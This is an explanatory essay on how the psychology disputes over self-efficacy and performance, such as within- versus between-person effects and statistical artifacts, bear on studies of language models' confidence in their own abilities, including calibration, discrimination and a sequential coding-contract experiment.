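# What the disputes over self-efficacy and performance in psychology imply for AI models' reports on their own abilities

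## Self-efficacy, self-assessment and levels of comparison

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task successfully. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the concept in 1977, and much of the research since has tried to establish whether the belief itself helps people perform well. Research on self-assessment, a neighbouring field, compares what people think of their performance with how they actually perform. In recent years researchers have begun to study large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a similar way. They ask a model how likely it is to solve a problem, let it try, and compare the estimate with the result. A trustworthy estimate would help people decide which tasks to give a model and which of its answers to check.

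### What self-efficacy is

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, defined an efficacy expectation as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required" for some outcome. He distinguished this from an outcome expectancy, a person's estimate that the behaviour will lead to the outcome. A student has a high outcome expectancy but low self-efficacy if she feels certain that forty hours of revision would earn her a pass but doubts that she can make herself do it.

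Self-efficacy is a belief about particular tasks, and Bandura measured it that way. In one experiment, he gave adults with a severe fear of snakes a list of 18 tasks in order of increasing threat. They marked the tasks they thought they could do and rated their certainty about each on a 100-point scale. Bandura then checked each judgement against what the person did. He did not rely on totals because someone who expected to manage nine tasks, and managed nine, might not have managed the same nine.

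Self-esteem is a person's overall regard for themselves, which is broader than self-efficacy. People can think well of themselves and still know that they cannot sing. Bandura saw little use in speaking of self-efficacy in general terms. He expected even a person's self-efficacy for public speaking to vary with the subject, the format and the audience.

Confidence in a given answer is also a judgement about something that already exists, whereas self-efficacy concerns a future performance, which effort can change. In Bandura's theory, self-efficacy matters because it affects whether people attempt a task, how hard they work at it and how long they persist.

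Self-efficacy is also not the same as ability. Bandura wrote that expectation alone will not produce a performance if the person lacks the skills. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982), he added that efficacy judgements influence people's choices "whether accurate or faulty".

### The two disputes

Bandura held that self-efficacy raises performance. In 2001 and 2002, the psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues published studies suggesting that it can lower performance, and Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers should compare different people or follow the same person across attempts.

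The other dispute is about how accurately people judge their own performance. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that low scorers overestimate themselves most and high scorers least, now called the Dunning-Kruger pattern. They took this as a sign that poor performers lack the insight to see how poorly they do. Critics reply that a statistical effect, regression toward the mean, could produce much the same pattern when combined with the better-than-average effect. Regression toward the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme value on one measure to be less extreme on another, imperfectly related one. The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person.

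### How a language model reports on itself

A model self-report is any statement a language model makes about its own ability, correctness or behaviour. These reports take several forms, and it matters when the model makes them.

An *advance estimate* comes before the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and had them do the tasks in separate requests. This form is the closest to self-efficacy in its timing. But because the requests are separate, the estimate cannot make the model try harder, and this effect on effort is the part of Bandura's theory that made self-efficacy interesting.

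Some supposedly advance estimates also come after the model has begun working on the problem. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and may solve the problem there before stating how likely they are to solve it. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned this working off for their short tasks. Moran and Whiting (2026) left it on in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, and concluded that some of their models had tried to solve the mathematics problems when asked only about their confidence.

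An *after-the-fact estimate* is made once an answer exists. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a model a finished change to a computer program and asked it for the probability that the change was correct. A separate run of the same model had written the change. "Self" here therefore means the same model but not the same run, a distinction that has no real counterpart in a person.

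A *running estimate* is one the model gives during a task with many steps. Barkan and colleagues asked for one after every tool call (each use of an outside tool, such as a command line) and allowed up to 70 calls per task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for one when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete.

A *general questionnaire* involves no particular task. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own traits, such as how guarded or wordy they are, with ratings of their behaviour. Its questionnaire is closer to a personality test than to Bandura's list of 18 tasks.

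Researchers also differ in how they measure a model's confidence. Many ask the model for a number, while Moran and Whiting asked for a plain yes or no. Others ignore what the model states and use the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words of its answer. These methods do not measure the same thing, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so two studies of "confidence" may have less in common than they appear to.

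### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence on five of the questions and gets four of those right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

*Overconfidence* is average stated confidence minus the success rate. The average confidence is 75% and the success rate is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative figure would mean underconfidence.

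*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies of success. The model was right 80% of the time when it stated 90%, a gap of 10 points, and 40% of the time when it stated 60%, a gap of 20 points. Researchers often average such gaps, weighting each by its number of questions, to get an expected calibration error, which is 15 points here.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success had higher confidence in 12 of them, the failure did in 2, and 10 are ties, so the AUROC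 is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

These properties can come apart, as a change in the stated numbers shows. The answers stay the same in every row:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five questions, 60% on five | 15 points | 15 points | 0.71 |
| 75% on the same five, 45% on the others | 0 points | 5 points | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0 points | 0.50 |

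Subtracting 15 points from every estimate removes the overconfidence but doesn't change discrimination, because the estimates stay in the same order. Stating 60% for every answer gives perfect calibration but doesn't help identify which four answers are wrong.

Papers use different terms for discrimination. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses "sensitivity", and Moran and Whiting use "calibration". They define the term explicitly, but a reader who skips their definitions will misread their results.

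### Between people and within one person

Each of these measures describes one person or one model. The dispute over self-efficacy adds a different problem. In an invented example that illustrates it, three people take a test three times and rate their confidence beforehand from 0 to 100.

| Person | Confidence | Score | Average confidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 45, 40 | 50 | 45 |
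| B | 60, 70, 80 | 70, 65, 60 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 80, 90, 100 | 90, 85, 80 | 90 | 85 |

On average, B is 20 points more confident than A and scores 20 points higher, and C exceeds B by the same amounts. This is the *between-person relation*, found by comparing different people. For each person, however, an extra 10 points of confidence goes with a score 5 points lower. This is the *within-person relation*, found by comparing a person with themselves across occasions.

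A researcher who tested everyone only on the first occasion would see confidence of 40, 60 and 80 beside scores of 50, 70 and 90. The correlation would be perfect and positive, and the decline would not show. Pooling all nine results gives a correlation of about 0.76, which describes neither the averages nor any of the three people. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) shows more generally that a correlation from a single occasion mixes the between-person and within-person correlations.

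Such numbers could arise if C is more able than A and knows it, while all three prepare less when they feel sure of themselves. Bandura allowed for something like this in 1982, when he wrote that people who feel supremely capable of learning something see little need to prepare. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) describes a similar pattern in typing. People make more errors when they are forced to type faster, yet fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, because better typists are both faster and more accurate.

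The reversal is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation across a whole population has the opposite direction within every group in it. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, extended the idea from groups to individuals over time, treating each person as a group. They note that it is a counterintuitive property of combined data and not strictly a paradox.

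Results can also differ between levels without fully reversing. *A multi-study examination of intra-individual feedback loops between competence and value beliefs* (Theobald, Bäulke and colleagues, 2023) cites Schmitz and Skinner's 1993 study of homework. Pupils who generally spent more time on homework did it better, but a pupil who spent longer than usual did not do better than usual, possibly because the task was difficult for them.

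Peter Molenaar's *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004) argues that researchers may apply group findings to individuals only when the process they are studying is ergodic, a condition borrowed from mathematics and physics. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the condition's two parts. The process must be *stationary*, meaning that a person's average level and pattern of fluctuation stay the same over time. It must also be *homogeneous*, meaning that exactly the same model describes every person. If either part fails, results from comparing people need not hold for any individual, and results from studying an individual need not hold for comparisons between people.

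This condition is strict. Learning violates it because a learner's average changes. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that differences between people's averages also violate it, even when everyone changes in the same way. A, B and C are an example, since they share one downward slope and differ only in level.

Comparisons between people can still be informative under this condition. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that such comparisons provided most of the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Julia Rohrer and Kou Murayama, in *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking for*, add that an experiment on different people can reveal an average causal effect without any within-person data. Molenaar ruled out only the direct inference from a group's pattern to an individual's.

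### What "within one model" can mean

For a person, "within" normally means the same individual at different times. That meaning does not fully apply to a language model, because its parameters (the numbers set in training) stay fixed until the developer changes them, and a new conversation usually starts without any trace of the last one. Researchers have used "within" for at least four kinds of comparison.

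**Across questions.** One model answers many different questions, as in the ten-question example, and the researcher checks whether it is more confident on the ones it gets right. This differs from following A through three sittings of a comparable test because the questions vary in difficulty. Hard questions can lower both confidence and success, producing a positive relation even if the model's confidence reflects nothing specific to that model.

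Part of that difficulty is *shared difficulty*, the part common to all models. *Machine individuality* (2026) splits the variation in models' ratings of words, not of their own ability, into what all models agree on, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to a particular word, and a remainder. The same split works for confidence. If a model states 70% confidence on a question where models average 55%, and it averages 10 points above the others across all questions, then 5 points are specific to this model on this question, and some of that may be chance.

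**Across repeated samples.** Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses "within-model" for differences between repeated runs. Other studies vary the wording of the prompt, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes the single model in such studies as a population of responses. Repeating a question with identical wording holds difficulty constant. If the runs are independent and the settings fixed, it also meets Molenaar's requirement of stationarity by design. But the model carries nothing over from one run to the next, so these repetitions cannot show how success or failure affects later confidence. Homogeneity also remains doubtful, because Moran and Whiting found that some models tend to be more confident than others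 across quite different sets of questions.

**Across steps of one task**, earlier events do carry over, because the model's previous actions and their results remain in the text it processes. Running estimates are of this kind, as is an experiment in which Barkan and colleagues offered models nine paid tasks in a row and left the record of earlier successes and failures in view. This comparison is the closest equivalent to following a person over time, and stationarity is as doubtful as it is for a human learner, since each step changes that text. Whether two measurements share a conversation therefore matters, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats within-session and between-session comparisons of self-report and behaviour as separate designs.

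**Across versions.** A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a two-week retest of personality scores that covered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The average scores did not change significantly, but a retest like this compares two models that share a name. Trends "within" a developer's family of models, from older to newer or smaller to larger, are also relations between models, so Molenaar's condition applies to them as it does to a comparison of A, B and C.

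## Following the same person over time

People who feel more capable of doing a task usually do it better. *Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance* (Stajkovic and Luthans, 1998) combined 114 studies with 21,616 participants and found an average correlation of .38 between self-efficacy and performance at work.

Ability alone could produce such a correlation if skilled people perform well and know that they are skilled. Some researchers therefore hold past performance constant. Vancouver writes in *Response to Bandura* that the remaining correlation is typically negligible. Bandura objects that past performance is partly a result of self-efficacy, so holding it constant removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

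Vancouver accepts that Bandura could be right about this, so he measured the same people's self-efficacy before each of several attempts and studied the within-person relation between self-efficacy and performance. Stable ability cannot produce this relation because it is the same on every attempt.

### What the repeated measurements found

In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) had 56 undergraduates play a series of Mastermind games, in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from the feedback on each guess. Students who did well in one game felt more capable before the next. But when students felt more capable than usual, they tended to do worse. The between-person relation was positive, with a correlation of .54 between average self-efficacy and average performance in the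 Mastermind research.

The same reversal appeared in a university course. Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, questioned 63 students before each of five exams. Students with higher self-efficacy got better results than their classmates, but a student who felt more capable than usual was less motivated to study and did worse on the exam. Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, gave people repeated practice on an air traffic control task and also found that people performed worse when their self-efficacy for that task was higher than usual.

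Other researchers found that self-efficacy did not predict later performance, or that the direction of the relation depended on the circumstances. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) covered class exams and a computerised learning task. In both, good performance raised later self-efficacy, but self-efficacy did not predict better performance. *The role of performance feedback on the self-efficacy performance relationship* (Beattie, Woodman and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies by Schmidt and DeShon. In 2009, using the game Mastermind, they found that self-efficacy predicted better performance after a poor game and worse performance after a good one. In 2010, using anagrams, they found that self-efficacy had a positive effect for participants who were told how many solutions there were and a negative effect for those who were not.

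Beattie and colleagues suspected that self-efficacy improves performance only if people also know how they have been doing. They had 87 people drive seven two-lap races in a simulator. One group learned only the time of the race they had just finished. The other had practised on the same track and also got a reminder of their best practice time. Beattie and colleagues concluded that self-efficacy improved performance in the next race only in the better-informed group.

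The direction of that result is uncertain. Participants expressed self-efficacy as the race time they thought they could achieve, so a lower number meant higher self-efficacy. If the analysis used those times without reversing them, the result points in the opposite direction. Two further experiments, on driving and golf putting, supported the original conclusion. The driving experiment avoided the problem by asking people how many seconds they could take off a baseline time.

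### Why feeling capable might reduce effort

Vancouver took his explanation from the control theory that William Powers published in 1973. In this theory, people compare where they think they are with where they want to be, and the gap drives their effort. High self-efficacy can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a student wants 80% in an exam and would get 65% if she took it today. She has 15 points to make up, but if she thinks she would get 75%, she sees a gap of only 5 points and may stop studying too soon.

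In Mastermind, the relevant goal is to think through the information from earlier guesses. Vancouver supposed that players who felt capable would believe they had thought enough, and so make guesses that the earlier feedback had already ruled out.

On this account, feeling capable does no harm if the student really is better prepared, because she studies less only as she needs less study. Her result suffers only when she overestimates her preparation and relies on that estimate to decide how long to study. Vancouver therefore expected any negative effect on performance to be weak. Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, add that working less on one task can free time for others and so improve the overall result.

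In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, Bandura and Locke argued that this theory leaves out the gaps people create for themselves by adopting more challenging goals. Vancouver agrees that self-efficacy makes people more willing to accept difficult goals. In the second study of the 2001 paper, with 185 undergraduates, self-efficacy predicted better performance among students with a difficult goal. Feeling capable might therefore lead a student to set a higher goal and then work less towards it.

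### Bandura's objections and Vancouver's replies

In 2003, Bandura and Locke responded to the negative findings by citing nine meta-analyses, each of which combined the results of many studies. Any between-person correlations in this evidence leave the within-person question open, but Bandura and Locke also cited other kinds of research, including work on goal setting.

Bandura returned to the subject in 2012 with a 36-page editorial in the *Journal of Management*. It listed 20 "methodological deficiencies" in four papers by Vancouver and his co-authors. The journal gave Vancouver five pages to respond, so he answered the list on a web page. He called 15 of the charges false or mostly false and the other five true but trivial.

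Bandura described Mastermind as a guessing game, in which self-efficacy would have little effect. Vancouver replied that some people were consistently better at it than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance. The first guess does depend on luck, so the researchers dropped any game that a player solved on the first try. After the first guess, players have information to reason from, so Vancouver's reply seems sufficient.

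Bandura also complained that the trials were unconnected, so that nothing a player did in one game built towards the next. Vancouver was unsure what this meant, but said that if Bandura meant self-efficacy helps only when people can gradually learn a task, he was adding a new condition to his theory. Vancouver acknowledged, though, that it is an empirical question whether the results carry over to tasks where performances build on one another. He saw little evidence that players' capacity changed during his short sessions, so the games provide little evidence about skills that take months to acquire.

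In their exam study, Vancouver and Kendall asked students, generally two days before the exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. They wanted to know how prepared the students felt at that moment. Vancouver thinks Bandura mistook the answers for forecasts of the actual grade. Forecasts would have included the benefit of the studying still to come.

Bandura also objected that Vancouver and his colleagues had dropped a more detailed measure, which asked students how confident they were of reaching each grade. Vancouver explained that some students had misread it and reported low confidence for a low grade because they were sure of getting a higher one.

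In the first 2001 study, students who reported higher goals also did worse in the next game. Both theories predict the opposite, and Bandura took the result as a sign that the task was flawed. Vancouver blamed the question, suspecting that students reported the score they expected as their "goal" to avoid looking silly by aiming too high. In the second study, the researchers assigned the goals themselves, and harder goals led to better performance.

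Bandura reported that a reanalysis of the exam study with newer software found no significant negative effect of self-efficacy on performance in any of 25 models. Vancouver said that only two of those models tested whether self-efficacy predicted performance. When he repeated the analysis, the p-value rose from .046 to .051, but the size of the effect did not change.

A result this close to the threshold is weak evidence under either program. Vancouver says he had not planned to test for an effect on exam performance and did so because a reviewer asked. The study's main finding, that students who felt better prepared planned to study less, held in both programs.

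### The average across studies

Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, combined the within-person studies and compared the two directions of influence:

| Within-person relation | Average correlation | After controlling for the linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy with later performance | .23 | .06 |
| Past performance with later self-efficacy | .40 | .30 |

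The trend matters because people tend to improve with practice and may also come to feel more capable. Two measures that both rise over ten trials will correlate even if neither affects the other. Once Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for the trend, the relation between self-efficacy and later performance was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance.

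The average also combines conflicting results. According to Beattie and colleagues, about a third of the 38 studies in the meta-analysis found a positive relation, a third a negative one and a third none. An average near zero could therefore reflect real effects in both directions under different conditions. Sitzmann and Yeo looked for such conditions and found correlations between self-efficacy and later performance ranging from –.02 to .33.

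Controlling for the trend can also remove part of self-efficacy's effect, if self-efficacy helps people improve steadily. Bandura saw much the same problem in controlling for past performance.

### How chance can produce a negative relation

Another reason for caution about the negative findings is that some of the usual methods for studying one person over time produce a negative relation even when self-efficacy has no effect.

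Suppose someone takes a test five times and their scores vary only by chance around a fixed level. To study changes within the person, a researcher subtracts the person's average from each score. These deviations must add up to zero. If one score is 10 points above the average, the other four must together be 10 points below it, or 2.5 points each on average. A high score therefore tends to come with lower scores on the other attempts.

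The exact size follows from the same fact. Let V be the variance of each deviation and C the covariance between any two of them. The sum of the deviations is always zero, so its variance is zero too:

T × V + T × (T – 1) × C = 0

The correlation between any two deviations is C/V, which is therefore –1/(T – 1). With five trials it is –.25.

Suppose that before each trial the person expects to repeat their last score. Their self-efficacy then equals that score, and it correlates at –.25 with the next one when the researcher pools data from many such people. Feeling capable appears to do harm, although every score was random. The result is the same if the researcher centres the self-efficacy ratings and the scores separately.

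Real self-efficacy follows past performance less closely, which makes the artifact smaller. If the within-person correlation between the last score and self-efficacy is .40, as in Sitzmann and Yeo's average, and the rest of self-efficacy is unrelated to performance, the artifact is .40 times as large. Removing each person's straight-line trend doubles the full artifact to –2/(T – 1). Fitting one common trend to everybody largely avoids this doubling.

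| Trials per person | Self-efficacy copies the last score | Correlation of .40 with the last score | Copies the last score, individual trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | –.25 | –.10 | –.50 |
| 8 | –.14 | –.06 | –.29 |
| 10 | –.11 | –.04 | –.22 |
| 40 | –.03 | –.01 | –.05 |

Economists call this *Nickell bias*, after Stephen Nickell. It is best known from models that predict an outcome from its own earlier values. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that it can also arise in models that leave out those earlier values, if the outcome influences one of the predictors. Self-efficacy is such a predictor because it responds to past performance.

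The artifact affects studies that have few trials, subtract each person's average and use a measure of self-efficacy that follows earlier results. Vancouver and Kendall's study, which used five exams, is an obvious candidate. So are short laboratory studies, which *Exploring the possible negative effects of self-efficacy upon performance* criticises for using only 8 to 10 trials. In that paper's own study, golfers completed 40 trials of 20 putts each, and the results showed a weak positive effect in one of four sessions. Analysing all 40 trials together would nearly eliminate the artifact, but if the sessions had ten trials each and the analysis treated them separately, the artifact would be as large as in the shorter studies.

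Chance variation around each student's average might explain two puzzles in the exchange between Bandura and Vancouver. Bandura's reanalysis of the exam data found that students who had done better in one exam did worse in the next, which he considered a problem for the study. Chance variation would produce such a pattern. It could also produce the negative relation between goals and performance in Mastermind if, as Vancouver suspected, students' stated goals followed their recent scores. Vancouver dismissed that relation as probably spurious, but the same doubt applies to the self-efficacy ratings if they followed recent scores too.

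Still, the artifact cannot explain all the findings. It does not affect correlations across people who are each measured once. Nor does it explain why students who felt prepared planned to study less, unless their self-efficacy reflected their earlier study plans. It also cannot produce the effect of an experimental manipulation that does not depend on past scores. *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found a negative effect when self-efficacy was manipulated directly.

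Nobody appears to have tested the self-efficacy data for this artifact. A researcher could simulate scores in which self-efficacy has no effect, run the same analysis on the same number of trials, and compare the result with the published one. Economists have also developed corrections. Since the artifact pushes estimates downwards, correcting it might turn some negative results into null results and some null results into positive ones, and the average of .06 could be too low.

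### The order of measurement

Researchers who follow students over months or years often measure both self-efficacy and performance in each wave of data collection, then compare how well each predicts the other in the next wave. Earlier work found that performance had the stronger influence, but it used only studies that measured self-efficacy first in each wave. Talsma, Norris and Schuz (2019), in *Self-efficacy and academic performance*, combined studies that measured performance first and found that self-efficacy had the stronger influence.

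The reason is easier to see with the measurements written out in order, with S for self-efficacy and P for performance:

| Order in each wave | Sequence | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy first | S1, P1, S2, P2 | Performance on self-efficacy |
| Performance first | P1, S1, P2, S2 | Self-efficacy on performance |

When self-efficacy is measured first, the first performance (P1) comes directly before the second self-efficacy rating (S2), while two other measurements separate the first rating (S1) from the second performance (P2). When performance is measured first, S1 comes directly before P2. In both cases, the measurements that are closer together are more strongly related.

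Students who rate their self-efficacy after a test can also take the test into account. Talsma and colleagues call this "mastery-informed" self-efficacy. They conclude that because self-efficacy and performance affect each other in a loop, their relative influence depends on when researchers measure them. A study that measures them in only one order therefore cannot show which influence is stronger in general.

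Trial-by-trial experiments such as Vancouver's are less prone to this problem, because each self-efficacy rating comes directly after one performance and directly before the next.

### The dispute over cross-lagged models

Talsma and colleagues used a *cross-lagged panel model*, a common method for data collected in waves. It predicts later performance from earlier self-efficacy while holding earlier performance constant, and does the same in the other direction. Researchers often interpret the results as the effects of self-efficacy and performance on each other.

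Much of the recent dispute about these models concerns *academic self-concept*, a student's view of their own competence in a subject. This is broader than self-efficacy, but the problem of cause and effect is the same. In *I Feel Competent, Therefore I Am*, Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues (2026) summarise the main criticism, which is that the standard model does not separate stable differences between students from changes within each student. If able students are generally more confident, this can appear in the model's results as an effect of confidence on later skill, even when the effect within each student is zero or negative.

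A common solution is to add a *random intercept*, which represents each student's stable level. When researchers did this, the effect of self-concept on skills tended to disappear. But in 2022, Marsh and colleagues tried a range of models with and without random intercepts, and self-concept and achievement predicted each other in all of them.

*Questionable prospective effects of self-esteem on anxiety and academic self-efficacy* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2025) makes a more general criticism. It re-examines a study by Cao and Liu of 2,298 Chinese university students, which had concluded that self-esteem increases academic self-efficacy and reduces anxiety. Here self-efficacy was the outcome. Sorjonen and Melin could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough to reproduce the results of such models.

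Among students with the same initial self-efficacy, those with higher self-esteem had higher self-efficacy later, with a standardised effect of .130. This agrees with Cao and Liu. But when Sorjonen and Melin looked at the change in self-efficacy from one year to the next, the effect was –.109, so by this measure self-esteem seemed to reduce self-efficacy.

The figures for anxiety show how this happens. The correlation between initial self-esteem and anxiety was –.378 in the first year and –.298 in the second. The correlation between anxiety in the two years was .530. These numbers lead to opposite conclusions:

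- With initial anxiety held constant, the expected second-year correlation is –.378 × .530, or –.20. The actual one is stronger, so self-esteem seems to reduce anxiety.
- In the analysis of change, the comparison is with the first-year correlation of –.378. The actual one is weaker, so self-esteem seems to increase anxiety.

The two analyses will disagree whenever the later correlation lies between these values. This condition is easily met because correlations usually weaken somewhat over time. Regression toward the mean can create both apparent effects without either being real. Among students with the same initial self-efficacy score, those with high self-esteem are more likely to have scored below their usual level, and their scores will tend to rise again. Sorjonen and Melin showed that even the direction of self-esteem's effect could not be determined from the evidence, though they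 did not prove that there is no effect. They recommend fitting several models and drawing causal conclusions only if the results agree.

Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues (2026) compared several models using data on more than 9,000 French vocational students, measured three times about eight months apart in mathematics and French. When students' skills were higher than usual, their self-concept was also higher in the same wave. A higher self-concept predicted higher skills in the next wave. The model included random intercepts, and the result held up in checks for measurement error and unmeasured causes. It also matched an earlier finding by Marsh and colleagues among German students.

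Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues propose that success raises self-concept within weeks, whereas self-concept improves skills slowly by increasing motivation and engagement. They did not test whether motivation or engagement changed. Marsh is also a co-author, so this is not a fully independent replication. The model assumes a direction for the relation between skills and self-concept within a wave, but the timing of the data cannot show that skills affected self-concept, because a same-wave relation could run in either direction.

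Wrong assumptions about timing can badly distort an estimated effect. On the website of the training company Statistical Horizons, the sociologist Paul Allison discusses models that remove each person's average and assume a delayed effect when the real effect is immediate. In one simple case, the estimate is half the size of the real effect and has the opposite sign, so a real effect of .40 would be estimated as –.20.

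The French and German studies also test something different from Vancouver's. They look at changes over months, while a game of Mastermind is over quickly and Vancouver and Kendall measured self-efficacy only days before an exam. A student could ease off before one exam because she feels prepared, and still learn more over a year because she believes she is good at the subject.

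## Following the same model before, during and after a task

Researchers can measure a language model repeatedly by asking it for an estimate before every task or after every step of one. Barkan and colleagues did both in three experiments on models released up to late 2025.

### Estimates before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues took their 1,140 short programming tasks from a collection called BigCodeBench. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned it that failing later would be "a very costly mistake", which should have discouraged inflated estimates.

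The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and all of them were overconfident. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they would solve.

More capable models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC appeared to improve as general capability rose. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. These comparisons are all between models, so they do not show whether a single model's estimates improve with experience.

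### Nine contracts in a row

The next experiment is closer to Vancouver's games of Mastermind. The model plays a contractor who receives nine offers. Each offer is a BigCodeBench problem that pays $1 for a correct solution and costs $1 for a wrong one. The model states its chance of success and accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program and learns whether the program passed. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 of these nine-offer sequences, and the model could solve half the tasks in them.

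With that mix, if a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can solve and a share *b* of those it cannot, its average profit per contract is (*a* – *b*)/2 dollars. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents, and one that accepted everything would earn nothing.

| Model | Average confidence, contract 1 to 9 | AUROC | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Almost unchanged | Slightly higher | Stayed near zero |
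| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Somewhat lower | No improvement | Rose |
| GPT 4.5 | Lower | Slightly higher | Rose sharply |

The other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of them. No model lost its overconfidence entirely. Average estimates stayed above 50% even though the models could do only half the tasks.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling the tasks apart. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of them. Suppose a model at first accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 80% of those it cannot, for a profit of 7.5 cents per contract. If it later accepts only 70% and 30%, its profit rises to 20 cents. Its estimates can still rank the tasks exactly as before, leaving its AUROC unchanged, because it has learned how cautious to be rather than which tasks it can do.

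It is also unclear whether the failures caused this caution. The instructions told the models to treat any failed contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be "more judicious in the future", and a reminder to reflect on past results followed every contract. The published results give the average at each position in the sequence, and a fall from the first contract to the ninth could come from the failures or from the repeated reminders.

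The same data could help separate these explanations. The 512 sequences contain every order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so what came before a contract is unrelated to the contract. A researcher could compare a model's confidence after mostly solvable tasks with its confidence after mostly unsolvable ones. Any difference beyond chance would be an effect of that history. The –1/(T – 1) artifact doesn't affect the published results, because Barkan and colleagues compare sequences at the same position and don't subtract an average from each one.

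Models received feedback only on contracts they accepted. Failing an accepted task showed that a model had been too confident, but no feedback showed when it had declined a task it could have solved. The experiment can therefore correct overconfidence much more easily than underconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the confidence cut-off that best predicted which contracts a model accepted. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions, which they took as support for treating the stated estimates as genuine.

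The support is weaker than it looks. A model that accepts 95% of contracts would score at least 95% on this test with the cut-off at zero, even if its estimates were unrelated to its choices. The model also gave its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so it may have based the decision on the number it had just written. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a harder test.

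The cut-offs were higher than 50%, the level above which accepting gains more than it loses on average. Barkan and colleagues infer that the models are risk-averse. But a model that discounted its own inflated estimates would behave the same way.

### When researchers choose tasks by their outcome

Barkan and colleagues used earlier results to pick the contracts so that half were solvable. Selecting tasks this way can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

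Suppose a model faces 1,000 tasks. It has an 80% chance of solving each of the first 500 and a 40% chance on each of the rest, and it states exactly those chances.

| Stated chance | Tasks | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Average stated chance | 60% | 66.7% | 50% |

Across all 1,000 tasks, the average estimate and the success rate are both 60%. If a researcher draws equal numbers of solved and failed tasks, the success rate in the sample is 50% by construction. The average estimate is 58.3%, halfway between the averages for solved tasks (66.7%) and failed tasks (50%). The model therefore appears overconfident by about 8 points, even though all its estimates were right.

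For any perfectly calibrated model, the size of this error is

(*m* – 0.5) × (1 – *R*)

where *m* is the success rate on the full set and *R* is the share of the variance in outcomes that the estimates account for. In the example *R* is one sixth, which gives 0.1 × 5/6, or 0.083. A calibrated model that solves fewer than half of the full set would look underconfident instead. The error disappears if the estimates predict every outcome.

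According to their appendix, Barkan and colleagues drew half the contract tasks from 271 that every tested model had solved and half from 193 that every one had failed. This left out 676 tasks on which the models' results differed. For GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced any task that did not fit this pattern.

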